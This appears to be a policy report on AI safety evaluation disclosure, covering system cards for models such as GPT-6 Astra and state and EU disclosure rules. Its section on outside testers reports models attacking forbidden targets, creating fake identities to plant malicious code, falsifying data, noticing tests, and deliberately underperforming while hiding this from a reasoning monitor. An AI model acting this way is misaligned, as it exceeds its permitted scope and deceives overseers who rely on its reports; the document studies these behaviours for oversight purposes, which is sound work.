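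| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Alignment | Fable 5 "very low", with nothing new of concern in Opus 5 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Alignment | Low rather than very low |

The February rating comes from a separate risk report, in which Anthropic defined sabotage as autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded cases in which people deliberately cause the harm.

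Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the September rating to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents. By this account, the company had become less sure of its earlier judgement, and the new model had not necessarily behaved worse in tests. On its own, the rating "low" could mean either that Anthropic thinks harm is more likely or that it is less certain how likely harm is.

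The July and September ratings are also for different models, so some increase in risk would be unsurprising even without the incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, while Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of a more advanced model, with different levels of safeguards. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi judged Opus 5 weaker at the most dangerous cyber and biological tasks, partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training.

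The wording also appears to be loose. In a third-party copy of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic writes that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". Six weeks later, the Opus 5 card stated that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. Anthropic may have revised the rating in between, or one of the cards may be carelessly worded. If the June wording is right, the rating for this line of models was "low" in both June and September, and the apparent change comes from the July card.

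The most defensible reading is that Anthropic's stated reason for the change was new evidence about incidents, that the model was also more capable, and that inconsistent wording makes it impossible to judge how large the change was. If the incidents cast doubt on the methods behind the earlier ratings, the "very low" ratings for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 also deserve less trust than they did when those cards came out.

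Anthropic's changelogs are more exact on small points. In June it corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in its account of one test. A token is a fragment of text, and the budget limits how much a model can read and write. Anyone who repeated the test from the first version would have limited the model to 1M tokens and probably found a lower score.

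### What outside testers found

Several outside organisations tested Astra before release, and OpenAI summarised their findings in its card. The testers mostly agreed with OpenAI about what Astra could do, but were less reassuring about how it behaved.

SecureBio reported a score of 57.8% on its virology test. This looks different from both of OpenAI's scores because SecureBio excludes refused questions. OpenAI's two scores imply that Astra lost about 7.3% of the questions to refusals. Excluding those questions gives 55.78 ÷ 0.927, or 60.2%. The remaining 2.4-point gap is small enough to come from normal variation or SecureBio's use of a pre-release version.

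On two other tests of biological knowledge, Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's view that refusals explain most of the jump in Astra's adjusted scores. Astra improved more on practical tasks. A version without refusals reproduced biological AI models from published papers to 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full credit on a test of evading biological screening, although SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would work efficiently or reliably in practice.

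Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of attacks on a hardened browser and kernel. The test conditions differed, since OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. OpenAI and Irregular may also mean different things by "hardened". The card doesn't explain the difference, but it should, because the Critical rating depends heavily on what that word means.

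The most important disagreement is over whether Astra stays within its limits. OpenAI gave it extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby that it was not supposed to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and can't show that Astra would respect every boundary.

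The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test and got a different result. It also used difficult hacking tasks, but made internet access appear to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the tools and targets, so no real systems were at risk. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the task, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

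The card gives no AISI attack rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell whether Astra did better or worse than its predecessor on this test.

Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it treated the setting as simulated, the results are poor evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was still investigating this possibility when the card came out. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted to.

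Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way. Astra had mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one effort setting and 51% at the highest. OpenAI's summary calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". The alignment section lists limitations, but someone who reads only the summary would not learn how little weight Apollo puts on its own result.

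### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI mostly gives specific reasons for withholding information. It doesn't name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, or describe the attacks in detail, because some systems may still be unpatched. It does the same for the software in Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI should be able to publish the details once the makers have fixed the flaws.

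OpenAI will probably keep the scenarios it uses to think through biological attacks private for longer. It considers the scenarios themselves dangerous information, and showed them to selected outside experts for comment. It also keeps a full internal report on its safeguards and publishes only a summary, since the rest might help attackers. OpenAI's leaders relied on the full report to decide that the safeguards were good enough for release.

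OpenAI also keeps the laboratory data behind some of its biology tests unpublished, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

Other omissions have no stated reason. Four private firms tried to break Astra's safeguards and found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but the card doesn't name the firms. OpenAI also doesn't explain why it left out the pass mark for research debugging, which wouldn't help an attacker.

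Anthropic's cards are longer and cover more topics than OpenAI's. In *GPT-5.6*, Zvi complained that OpenAI's cards leave out a lot that Anthropic's include. Gaps in the Astra card therefore don't indicate what Anthropic discloses.

### What an outsider can check

The health results are a good example of disclosure because readers can reproduce the score adjustment. Graders tend to reward long answers, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians. It subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment, with answers averaging 3,185 characters. The penalty is 1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47, or 3.5 points, which gives the published score of 64.7.

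The adjustment made little difference to Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reversed the result for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the card on 22 September.

| Model | Average answer length | Score before adjustment | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 characters | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1,573 characters | 59.5 | 60.8 |

GPT-6 Sol scored 4.6 points worse than its predecessor before the adjustment and 0.3 points better after it. OpenAI's rule is reasonable, but a clinician who values longer answers could fairly prefer the raw scores. The card includes both sets of scores and the formula, so readers can choose which scores to use.

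Readers can also calculate a margin of error for some of the alignment results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and used an AI monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% range for that reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But OpenAI's employees produced the original tasks, and only OpenAI can check whether the monitor flagged the right cases.

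Readers can interpret other results only roughly. OpenAI reports no attacks by Astra on the planted target but doesn't give the number of runs, and zero attacks is weaker evidence if there were few runs. On the updated version, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned task honestly in 0.3% of cases, which requires at least 286 runs. If Astra also had 286 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 1%.

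Readers have to take the browser attack on trust until OpenAI names the target. They also have to take on trust the debugging score, the finding that no serious way around the safeguards turned up, and that Astra performed as well as it could. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra underperformed in the capability tests without being told to, but concedes that it probably couldn't catch such underperformance reliably. A full list of attempts, graders and pass marks would not reveal it either.

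## Disclosure duties in American state laws and proposals

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but none expressly requires them to publish how they ran or scored a test. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to include the pass mark for research debugging in its report on GPT-6 Astra, and the company left it out.

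New York came closest to requiring AI developers to disclose their evaluation methods. Its legislature passed a bill requiring them to record tests in enough detail for others to repeat, but repealed that requirement before it took effect.

### What SB 53 requires before release

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must publish a "transparency report" before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact them, none of which concerns safety tests.

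Developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also summarise how far outside evaluators took part and what else they did under their safety framework, the published document explaining how they manage such risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A developer can therefore leave out ordinary tests of medical advice, such as the one OpenAI misconfigured for Astra.

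SB 53 doesn't define "summaries" or require them to include the harness, the number of attempts, the grader or a margin of error. In the invented test of breaking into a company network, the developer required extra safeguards above a score of 50%. The developer could write that it had tested the model under its framework, that the model scored 30%, below the threshold, and that one outside evaluator took part. That would arguably be enough to comply, but readers would not learn that the model had solved 55% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts. A court might find such a summary too thin or misleading, but SB 53 contains no list of required details to check it against.

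In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers had been reporting too little. SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did little to standardise it. Developers can meet the duty with an ordinary system card. They are "encouraged, but not required" to follow industry best practice, so using the STREAM standard is still voluntary.

A developer might also disclose its methods in its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe there how it approaches ten topics, including how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and then to comply with what it has written. A developer that commits to allowing five attempts at every task must allow five, but the law doesn't require it to commit to any particular number.

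California's SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. British pollsters must also declare a change of method, but the published overview of their rules doesn't mention having to give a reason. The Californian duty covers only the framework, so when OpenAI replaced the grader for one of its cyber tests between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, SB 53 would have required an announcement only if the framework had specified the old grader.

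### Redactions, false statements and fines

Developers may redact what they publish under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for not naming the browser that Astra broke into.

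The rule probably doesn't apply to information that a developer never put in the document. If a summary doesn't mention a pass mark, the developer has no redaction to explain. Trade secrecy is also a broad ground for redaction, and could cover elicitation methods that wouldn't help an attacker.

SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake is protected only if it was also reasonable. If a developer misconfigured a test of its model's biological weapons capabilities and published the result, a court would have to decide whether a careful company would have noticed the error.

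SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Large developers can be fined for missing reports, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish the basic report and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for those that break these rules.

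Employees may be better placed than readers to catch a false result. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. For example, an engineer could report colleagues who dropped failed runs to make a dangerous model look safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no such protections.

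### The replication duty that New York repealed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments removed the replication duty and replaced much of the text with wording similar to California's, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that several important provisions survived.

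As first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required developers to publish a safety protocol that would "describe in detail the testing procedure" for judging whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep the record for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

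In the invented network test, such a record would have needed the model version, harness, prompts, number of attempts, scoring rule and probably the rule for crashed runs. It might not have explained where the 50% threshold came from, because someone can repeat a test without knowing the reason for its pass mark. Developers had some leeway, because they had to keep the record only "as and when reasonably possible".

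The test records would have stayed with the developer. The Attorney General could ask to see the safety protocol, but the bill gave no similar right to the test records, and outside researchers were entitled only to the published version of the protocol. Investigators might still have obtained the records in a lawsuit. The inquiry into the 2015 British polls shows why keeping such records matters, since the one effect it could not reproduce came from a step that ICM had done by hand.

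The amending bill, New York State Senate (2026), repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place.

| | As first passed | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of a large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published account of method | The testing procedure, "in detail" | How the developer handles thresholds and their assessment, "in detail" |
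| Test records | Enough for others to repeat the test | No duty |
| Test results | No duty to publish | Summaries published by release |
| Banned statements | Knowingly false or materially misleading ones, including omissions | Materially false or misleading ones, unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

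The amended law is weaker on method and fines, but it requires developers to publish summaries of their results, which the first version did not. Its ban on false statements is also stricter about carelessness. A company that carelessly published a wrong score could have defended itself under the first version by showing that it didn't know the score was wrong, but under the amended law it must also have acted reasonably. But the first version expressly banned misleading omissions, which would have made it easier to challenge a developer that published a score without mentioning the runs it had excluded.

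New York's law still requires slightly more than California's. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, and could probably use this power to require an account of test methods without a new law.

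*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on LessWrong, doubts that the department has the necessary expertise. It also objects that developers decide almost entirely how outsiders take part in assessments. The law requires developers to describe their use of third parties but sets no minimum. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law does not cover companies that only host or build on other developers' models.

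### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Its publication requirements closely follow California's, but it also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should help projects like *Evaluation Cards*, which collect some of their data automatically, but not when a developer hasn't published an evaluation setting.

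The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which a large developer must hire from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

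Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, a developer may make them work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor could perhaps recalculate a score on the developer's computers, but if she couldn't take notes, she would struggle to check her work later or ask a second expert about it.

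The audit covers compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and reports, not the safety of the model, but two duties in that section involve test results. A developer must follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. The section also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor would seem to have to compare the published summaries with the underlying results. This is the best opportunity in any of the state laws for an outsider to check a headline figure. But auditors may read their job more narrowly, because they have to report only whether the developer has "substantially complied" and where it has departed materially from the requirements.

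The auditor's report must describe the audit's method, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues found that reports rarely cover conflicts of interest, so this requirement would be an improvement, although the audit fee can stay secret. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The Act is less clear about what the state itself will see. It gives the Attorney General and the emergency management agency a right to the report "with redactions", but it also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom of information requests, which implies that they may sometimes have one.

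Opponents questioned who would be qualified to audit and what auditors would measure. Illinois's Senate Republican leader, John Curran, complained in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then clarified the qualifications, but Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Her objection is reasonable for vague frameworks, since people can easily disagree about whether a company used "appropriate" tests. But checking whether a published figure such as 30% matches the log of runs is mostly arithmetic.

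Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act doesn't name any, so two auditors could examine the same developer in different ways. Annual audits will also lag behind releases. Anthropic published at least four system cards between June and September 2026, and a mistake in the first could easily influence a release decision and several later comparisons before an audit found it.

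According to Wilson Sonsini, a federal standard can replace the Illinois duties only if it includes equivalent audits, while the comparable provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting. Congress could still override state law.

### California's verification organisations and auditor registry

California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants for designation must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. Each designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, along with any changes to the information in its application.

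Because the application includes the organisation's methods, this in effect requires the organisation to declare changes to them. It is the nearest American equivalent to the British pollsters' rule, but it applies to the checkers, not the developers. The first summaries are not due until at least 12 months after an organisation is designated, so they may not appear before 2029. The organisations can also redact them on much the same grounds as developers can.

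An earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing models, one set for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Common standards would have made different auditors' findings easier to compare. Under the final law, applicants propose methods and the agency judges whether the applicants are competent to use them. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework.

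A developer might still choose an audit because it could help in court. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to prefer an auditor who is likely to be lenient. SB 813 is meant to limit this by letting the agency withdraw an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest or failure to follow proper standards.

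The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry can help readers find out who checked a developer's claims, but an auditor's registration alone doesn't show that any published score is right.

### Federal bills and researchers' proposals

The VET AI Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, most directly addresses checking reported results. It defines outside assurance as an independent evaluation whose purposes include "verifying claims with respect to the functionality and testing" of an AI system. An evaluator would therefore examine both the model and the developer's claims about its tests. Evaluations would follow voluntary guidelines or standards.

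Other federal proposals would require testing. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) records one, a House bill introduced on 23 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including testing requirement* (2026) records another, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March. A duty to test would not by itself improve disclosure, because a company could run every required test and publish only that the model had passed.

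The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, proposed published safety plans and third-party audits, and also covered large chatbot providers.

Researchers have proposed more exact wording than legislators have, and STREAM is the most complete of these proposals. The table compares the state laws with STREAM on the three parts of exact disclosure.

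| Text | Variables | Targets | Method changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and results, with no list of details | How the developer approaches its thresholds, but no figures or sources | Changes to the framework, with reasons, but not to individual tests |
| New York, first version | Testing procedure in detail, plus private records that allow replication | No specific duty | New version of the protocol after a material change |
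| New York, amended | As in California | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, but machine-readable. An auditor can see more | As in California | As in California |
| California, SB 813 (verification organisations only) | Summary of methods every year | No specific duty | Changes to the methods in the application |
| STREAM (voluntary) | Most of the details needed | Reference score, its source and when the developer set the interpretation | No duty to compare with the developer's last report |

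No state law requires a developer to disclose that it has changed a test since its last report. This gap would be one of the easiest to fill, because one sentence modelled on the British rule would be enough and a list of changes would rarely reveal anything dangerous.

### What the first year of SB 53 can show

The RAISE Act is not yet in force and Illinois's audits are more than a year away, so SB 53 is the only source of early evidence on compliance. Much of that evidence is confidential. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public records requests.

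The office's first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents. The Attorney General must begin publishing similar reports on employees' disclosures on the same date. Neither the office nor the Attorney General has to state how many developers published a compliant safety report or how many safety reports contained mistakes. SB 53 also doesn't require any state body to read the safety reports, although the office must review the incident reports it receives.

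If the first official reports mention no problems with test results, that will be weak evidence that the results are sound. The British Polling Council's short list of complaints is similarly weak evidence that polls are sound, but the Council has a procedure for dissatisfied readers. SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them but doesn't require them to answer. Someone who thinks a safety report is misleading can write to the Attorney General but can't force a decision.

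Some developers disclose much more than the law requires. OpenAI's card for Astra includes individual test scores, lists of retired tests, and criticism from outside testers. SB 53 requires a summary of how far outside testers took part, and OpenAI also gave their main findings. It did not name the four private firms that tried to break Astra's safeguards, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require names. OpenAI probably included this detail more out of habit than because of the law, since it was publishing long system cards before SB 53 took effect.

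### Whether liability makes developers say less

Fines for false statements could discourage disclosure. Once a summary meets the legal minimum, every further claim about catastrophic risk might turn out to be wrong, while leaving it out carries little legal risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore replace a table of 40 test results with a single sentence saying that the model stayed below the company's threshold.

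Frameworks create a similar problem, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own promises. A developer that promises to give the model five attempts at every task breaks its framework if it allows only three because a release is late. If it had promised only "appropriate elicitation", almost any testing would satisfy that promise. The law may therefore encourage developers to be vague about the variables and targets that readers most need.

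But liability can also encourage detail. A developer that reports only that its model succeeded in 30% of runs might mislead readers who don't know that the model solved 55% of the tasks when given five attempts at each. A developer that publishes both figures with the scoring rule is much safer from a claim that it misled anyone. A record of the method also helps to show that a mistaken score was reasonable. Developers will therefore probably make fewer claims but explain the remaining ones better.

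Correcting a mistake likewise gives the Attorney General evidence that the original statement was false. But a company that knowingly leaves a wrong figure online can hardly claim good faith, so correcting it is probably safer.

The fines are small, which makes a large effect on candour less likely. A maximum of $1 million matters little to a company with billions in revenue, though bad publicity from a lawsuit could cost it much more. New York's original limits of $10 million and $30 million would have given lawyers more reason to cut information from safety reports.

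Developers had other reasons to disclose less. The average score in Wan and colleagues' transparency index fell before SB 53 took effect, though changes to the index may explain part of the drop. OpenAI published a long card for Astra despite the risk of liability, but it might have published a longer one without that risk.

A fairer test would compare claims about catastrophic risk, which the ban covers, with claims it doesn't cover, such as most of those about medical advice. Researchers could count the specific, checkable claims of each kind in the same companies' reports before and after January 2026. If, for example, claims about catastrophic risk fell from 50 to 40 per report while the others rose from 50 to 60, that would suggest that liability had made companies more guarded. However, the counts could also change because new models raise new risks and companies retire tests that have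 become too easy.

Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor will see the results even if the developer publishes less. In the network test, an auditor with the log would find the crashed runs, the stray password and the number of tasks solved, none of which a reader could discover from the published summary. Developers might also speak more freely to someone bound by confidentiality, although the auditor's findings could still lead to a fine.

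This reply works only if the auditor has a definite standard to check the results against. If the framework's 50% threshold applies to the share of tasks solved in five attempts, the model scored 55% and the developer should have added safeguards. If it applies to the share of successful runs, the model scored 30% and the developer complied. If the developer promised only "appropriate metrics" in the framework, the auditor can't point to a clear breach and would have to argue that the published 30% was misleading.

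Vague frameworks would therefore weaken audits as well as published reports. New York's law may help because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles its thresholds. A company that operates in both New York and Illinois would probably write one framework to satisfy both laws, so if New York enforces that requirement, auditors in Illinois will have more precise promises to check.

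## The European code of practice and reports made to a regulator

American state laws let developers keep most of the detail about their safety tests to themselves. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models are supposed to send that detail to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, while the public gets a summary. This arrangement is based on the AI Act, which binds companies that offer such models in Europe, and on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025.

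The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

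The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the amended law, requires developers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give the AI Office the documents on request. The only document it requires them to publish is a summary of their training content. RGPD's *Article 55* adds a duty to evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The code describes one way to meet these duties in much more detail.

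### What the AI Office receives

A company that follows the code sends the AI Office a "Model Report" on each model with systemic risk. Unlike the system cards that companies publish, the report can stay confidential. The table summarises what it must contain about evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the code's text.

| Subject | What the developer must report |
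|---|---|
| Methods | How it ran each relevant evaluation, what the tasks were and how it scored them |
| Elicitation | How it drew out the model's abilities |
| Results | All results relevant to systemic risk, with comparisons to human baselines where applicable, between versions of the model and between test settings |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office asks |
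| Uncertainty | Its safety margins, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which it could no longer justify the release |
| Testers | The access and resources it gave to its own testers and outside ones, any available outside reports, and why it chose those evaluators |

The code's provision on samples goes well beyond current practice in public reports. Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three safety reports they compared with STREAM. But five samples are too few to expose most mistakes. In the invented test of breaking into a company network, 12 of the 200 runs succeeded because of a stray password. Five random runs would have only a 27% chance of including at least one of those 12, while 50 would have a 97% chance. How useful the samples are for finding mistakes therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office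 asks for more.

The code requires rigorous evaluations and lists large samples and tests of statistical significance among the ways to demonstrate rigor, but it doesn't expressly require a confidence interval or a count of the crashed runs. A developer that left out the crashed runs without saying so would still have trouble claiming that it had described how it scored the test.

Pass marks mostly belong in a separate document, the developer's framework, which the AI Office also receives unredacted. For each of the main risks, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, the framework must define measurable levels of risk and justify them. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. A regulator would therefore have good reason to ask for the pass mark that OpenAI left out of its Astra card.

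The code also requires a developer to put as much effort into elicitation as the attackers it is worried about could, and to test the model with tools and software like those its customers will use. The developer must usually bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially. It can go without them if it looked for them early and found none, or if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

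These evaluators must have enough time, and the code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far less than the drafters had in mind. OpenAI may still have complied with the code, because the 20-day figure is only an example and the company may have relied on other testers to meet the requirement.

### Updates and changes of method

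A developer must update a Model Report when it has reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds. This could happen because the model has gained new tools, a serious incident has occurred, or better test methods have shown that the original assessment was wrong. If the developer is deliberately changing a model already on sale, it must update the report before customers get the new version.

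Developers must also update their reports on the most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if nothing about the model's abilities or behaviour has changed, if the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. Every update must include a changelog, with a version number and date, describing how and why the report has changed.

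The changelog compares two editions of a report on the same model. A new model normally gets a new report. The developer must explain how the new model's design and training differ from those of its other models, but the code does not expressly require it to list how the tests differ from those of the previous model. The British rule for pollsters would cover a change in tests between models.

### A new harness between two models

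Suppose a company tests its first model on 100 hacking tasks, using a harness that deletes the model's notes after each step. The model solves 40 tasks. The company then builds a harness that keeps the notes, and its second model solves 60. The second model would have solved only 46 with the old harness, so most of the 20-point rise comes from the new harness.

The company does nothing wrong by changing the harness. If its customers' software will keep notes, the code's elicitation rules practically require the test to keep them too. The issue is who learns about the change.

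| When | The AI Office | The public |
|---|---|---|
| By the second model's release | The full report, describing the new harness, or an interim report that can omit it | Possibly a summary, for which the code gives no deadline |
| Up to 15 business days later | The full report, if the company delayed it | No further duty |
| Later | More samples and records on request, and a changelog if the company updates the report | A summary of any update, if the company has to publish one |

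Two of these rules could leave the regulator uninformed for a while. With the AI Office's agreement, a company can start selling the model with an interim report that explains why the risk is acceptable but omits the test methods and results. When the full report arrives, the AI Office would have to compare it with the report on the first model and notice that the harness had changed. The five sample runs might help, since only one set would show saved notes.

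If the company ran the second model on both harnesses, it should report both scores, including the 46, because the code requires comparisons between test settings. If it never tried the old harness, it has no second score to report. To get that score, the AI Office would have to run the test itself or persuade the company to run it.

The first model's report might never mention the new harness. The company would have to update the report only if the harness made that model look dangerous enough to undermine the original case for release. If the second model came out about six months after the first, the company could probably skip the routine update too.

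The public would probably learn much less. The code requires a company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. A statement such as "Cyber capability has increased but remains below our threshold" might be enough. A company covered by California's law would at least have to publish its summary by the time it releases the model.

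The public is most likely to find out through outside evaluators. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than an earlier one. It generally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who ran both models on both harnesses could publish the comparison. But these terms are in the code's rules on post-release monitoring, so a company might still insist on approving what pre-release testers publish. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

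### Signatories and everyone else

The Commission's list of signatories to the code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* includes the code's warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

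Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), ALLAI expects this to involve independent evaluations, extensive documentation and an analysis of the gaps in the company's approach, and probably closer scrutiny from the regulator. A company that refuses to write a Model Report could therefore still have to supply much of the same information, but it could use a different format, which would make its results harder to compare with those of signatories.

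According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A regulator comparing a new model with an older one may therefore find that the older one has no full report yet.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before the Commission's powers took effect, it depended on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, though it has no such law to enforce.

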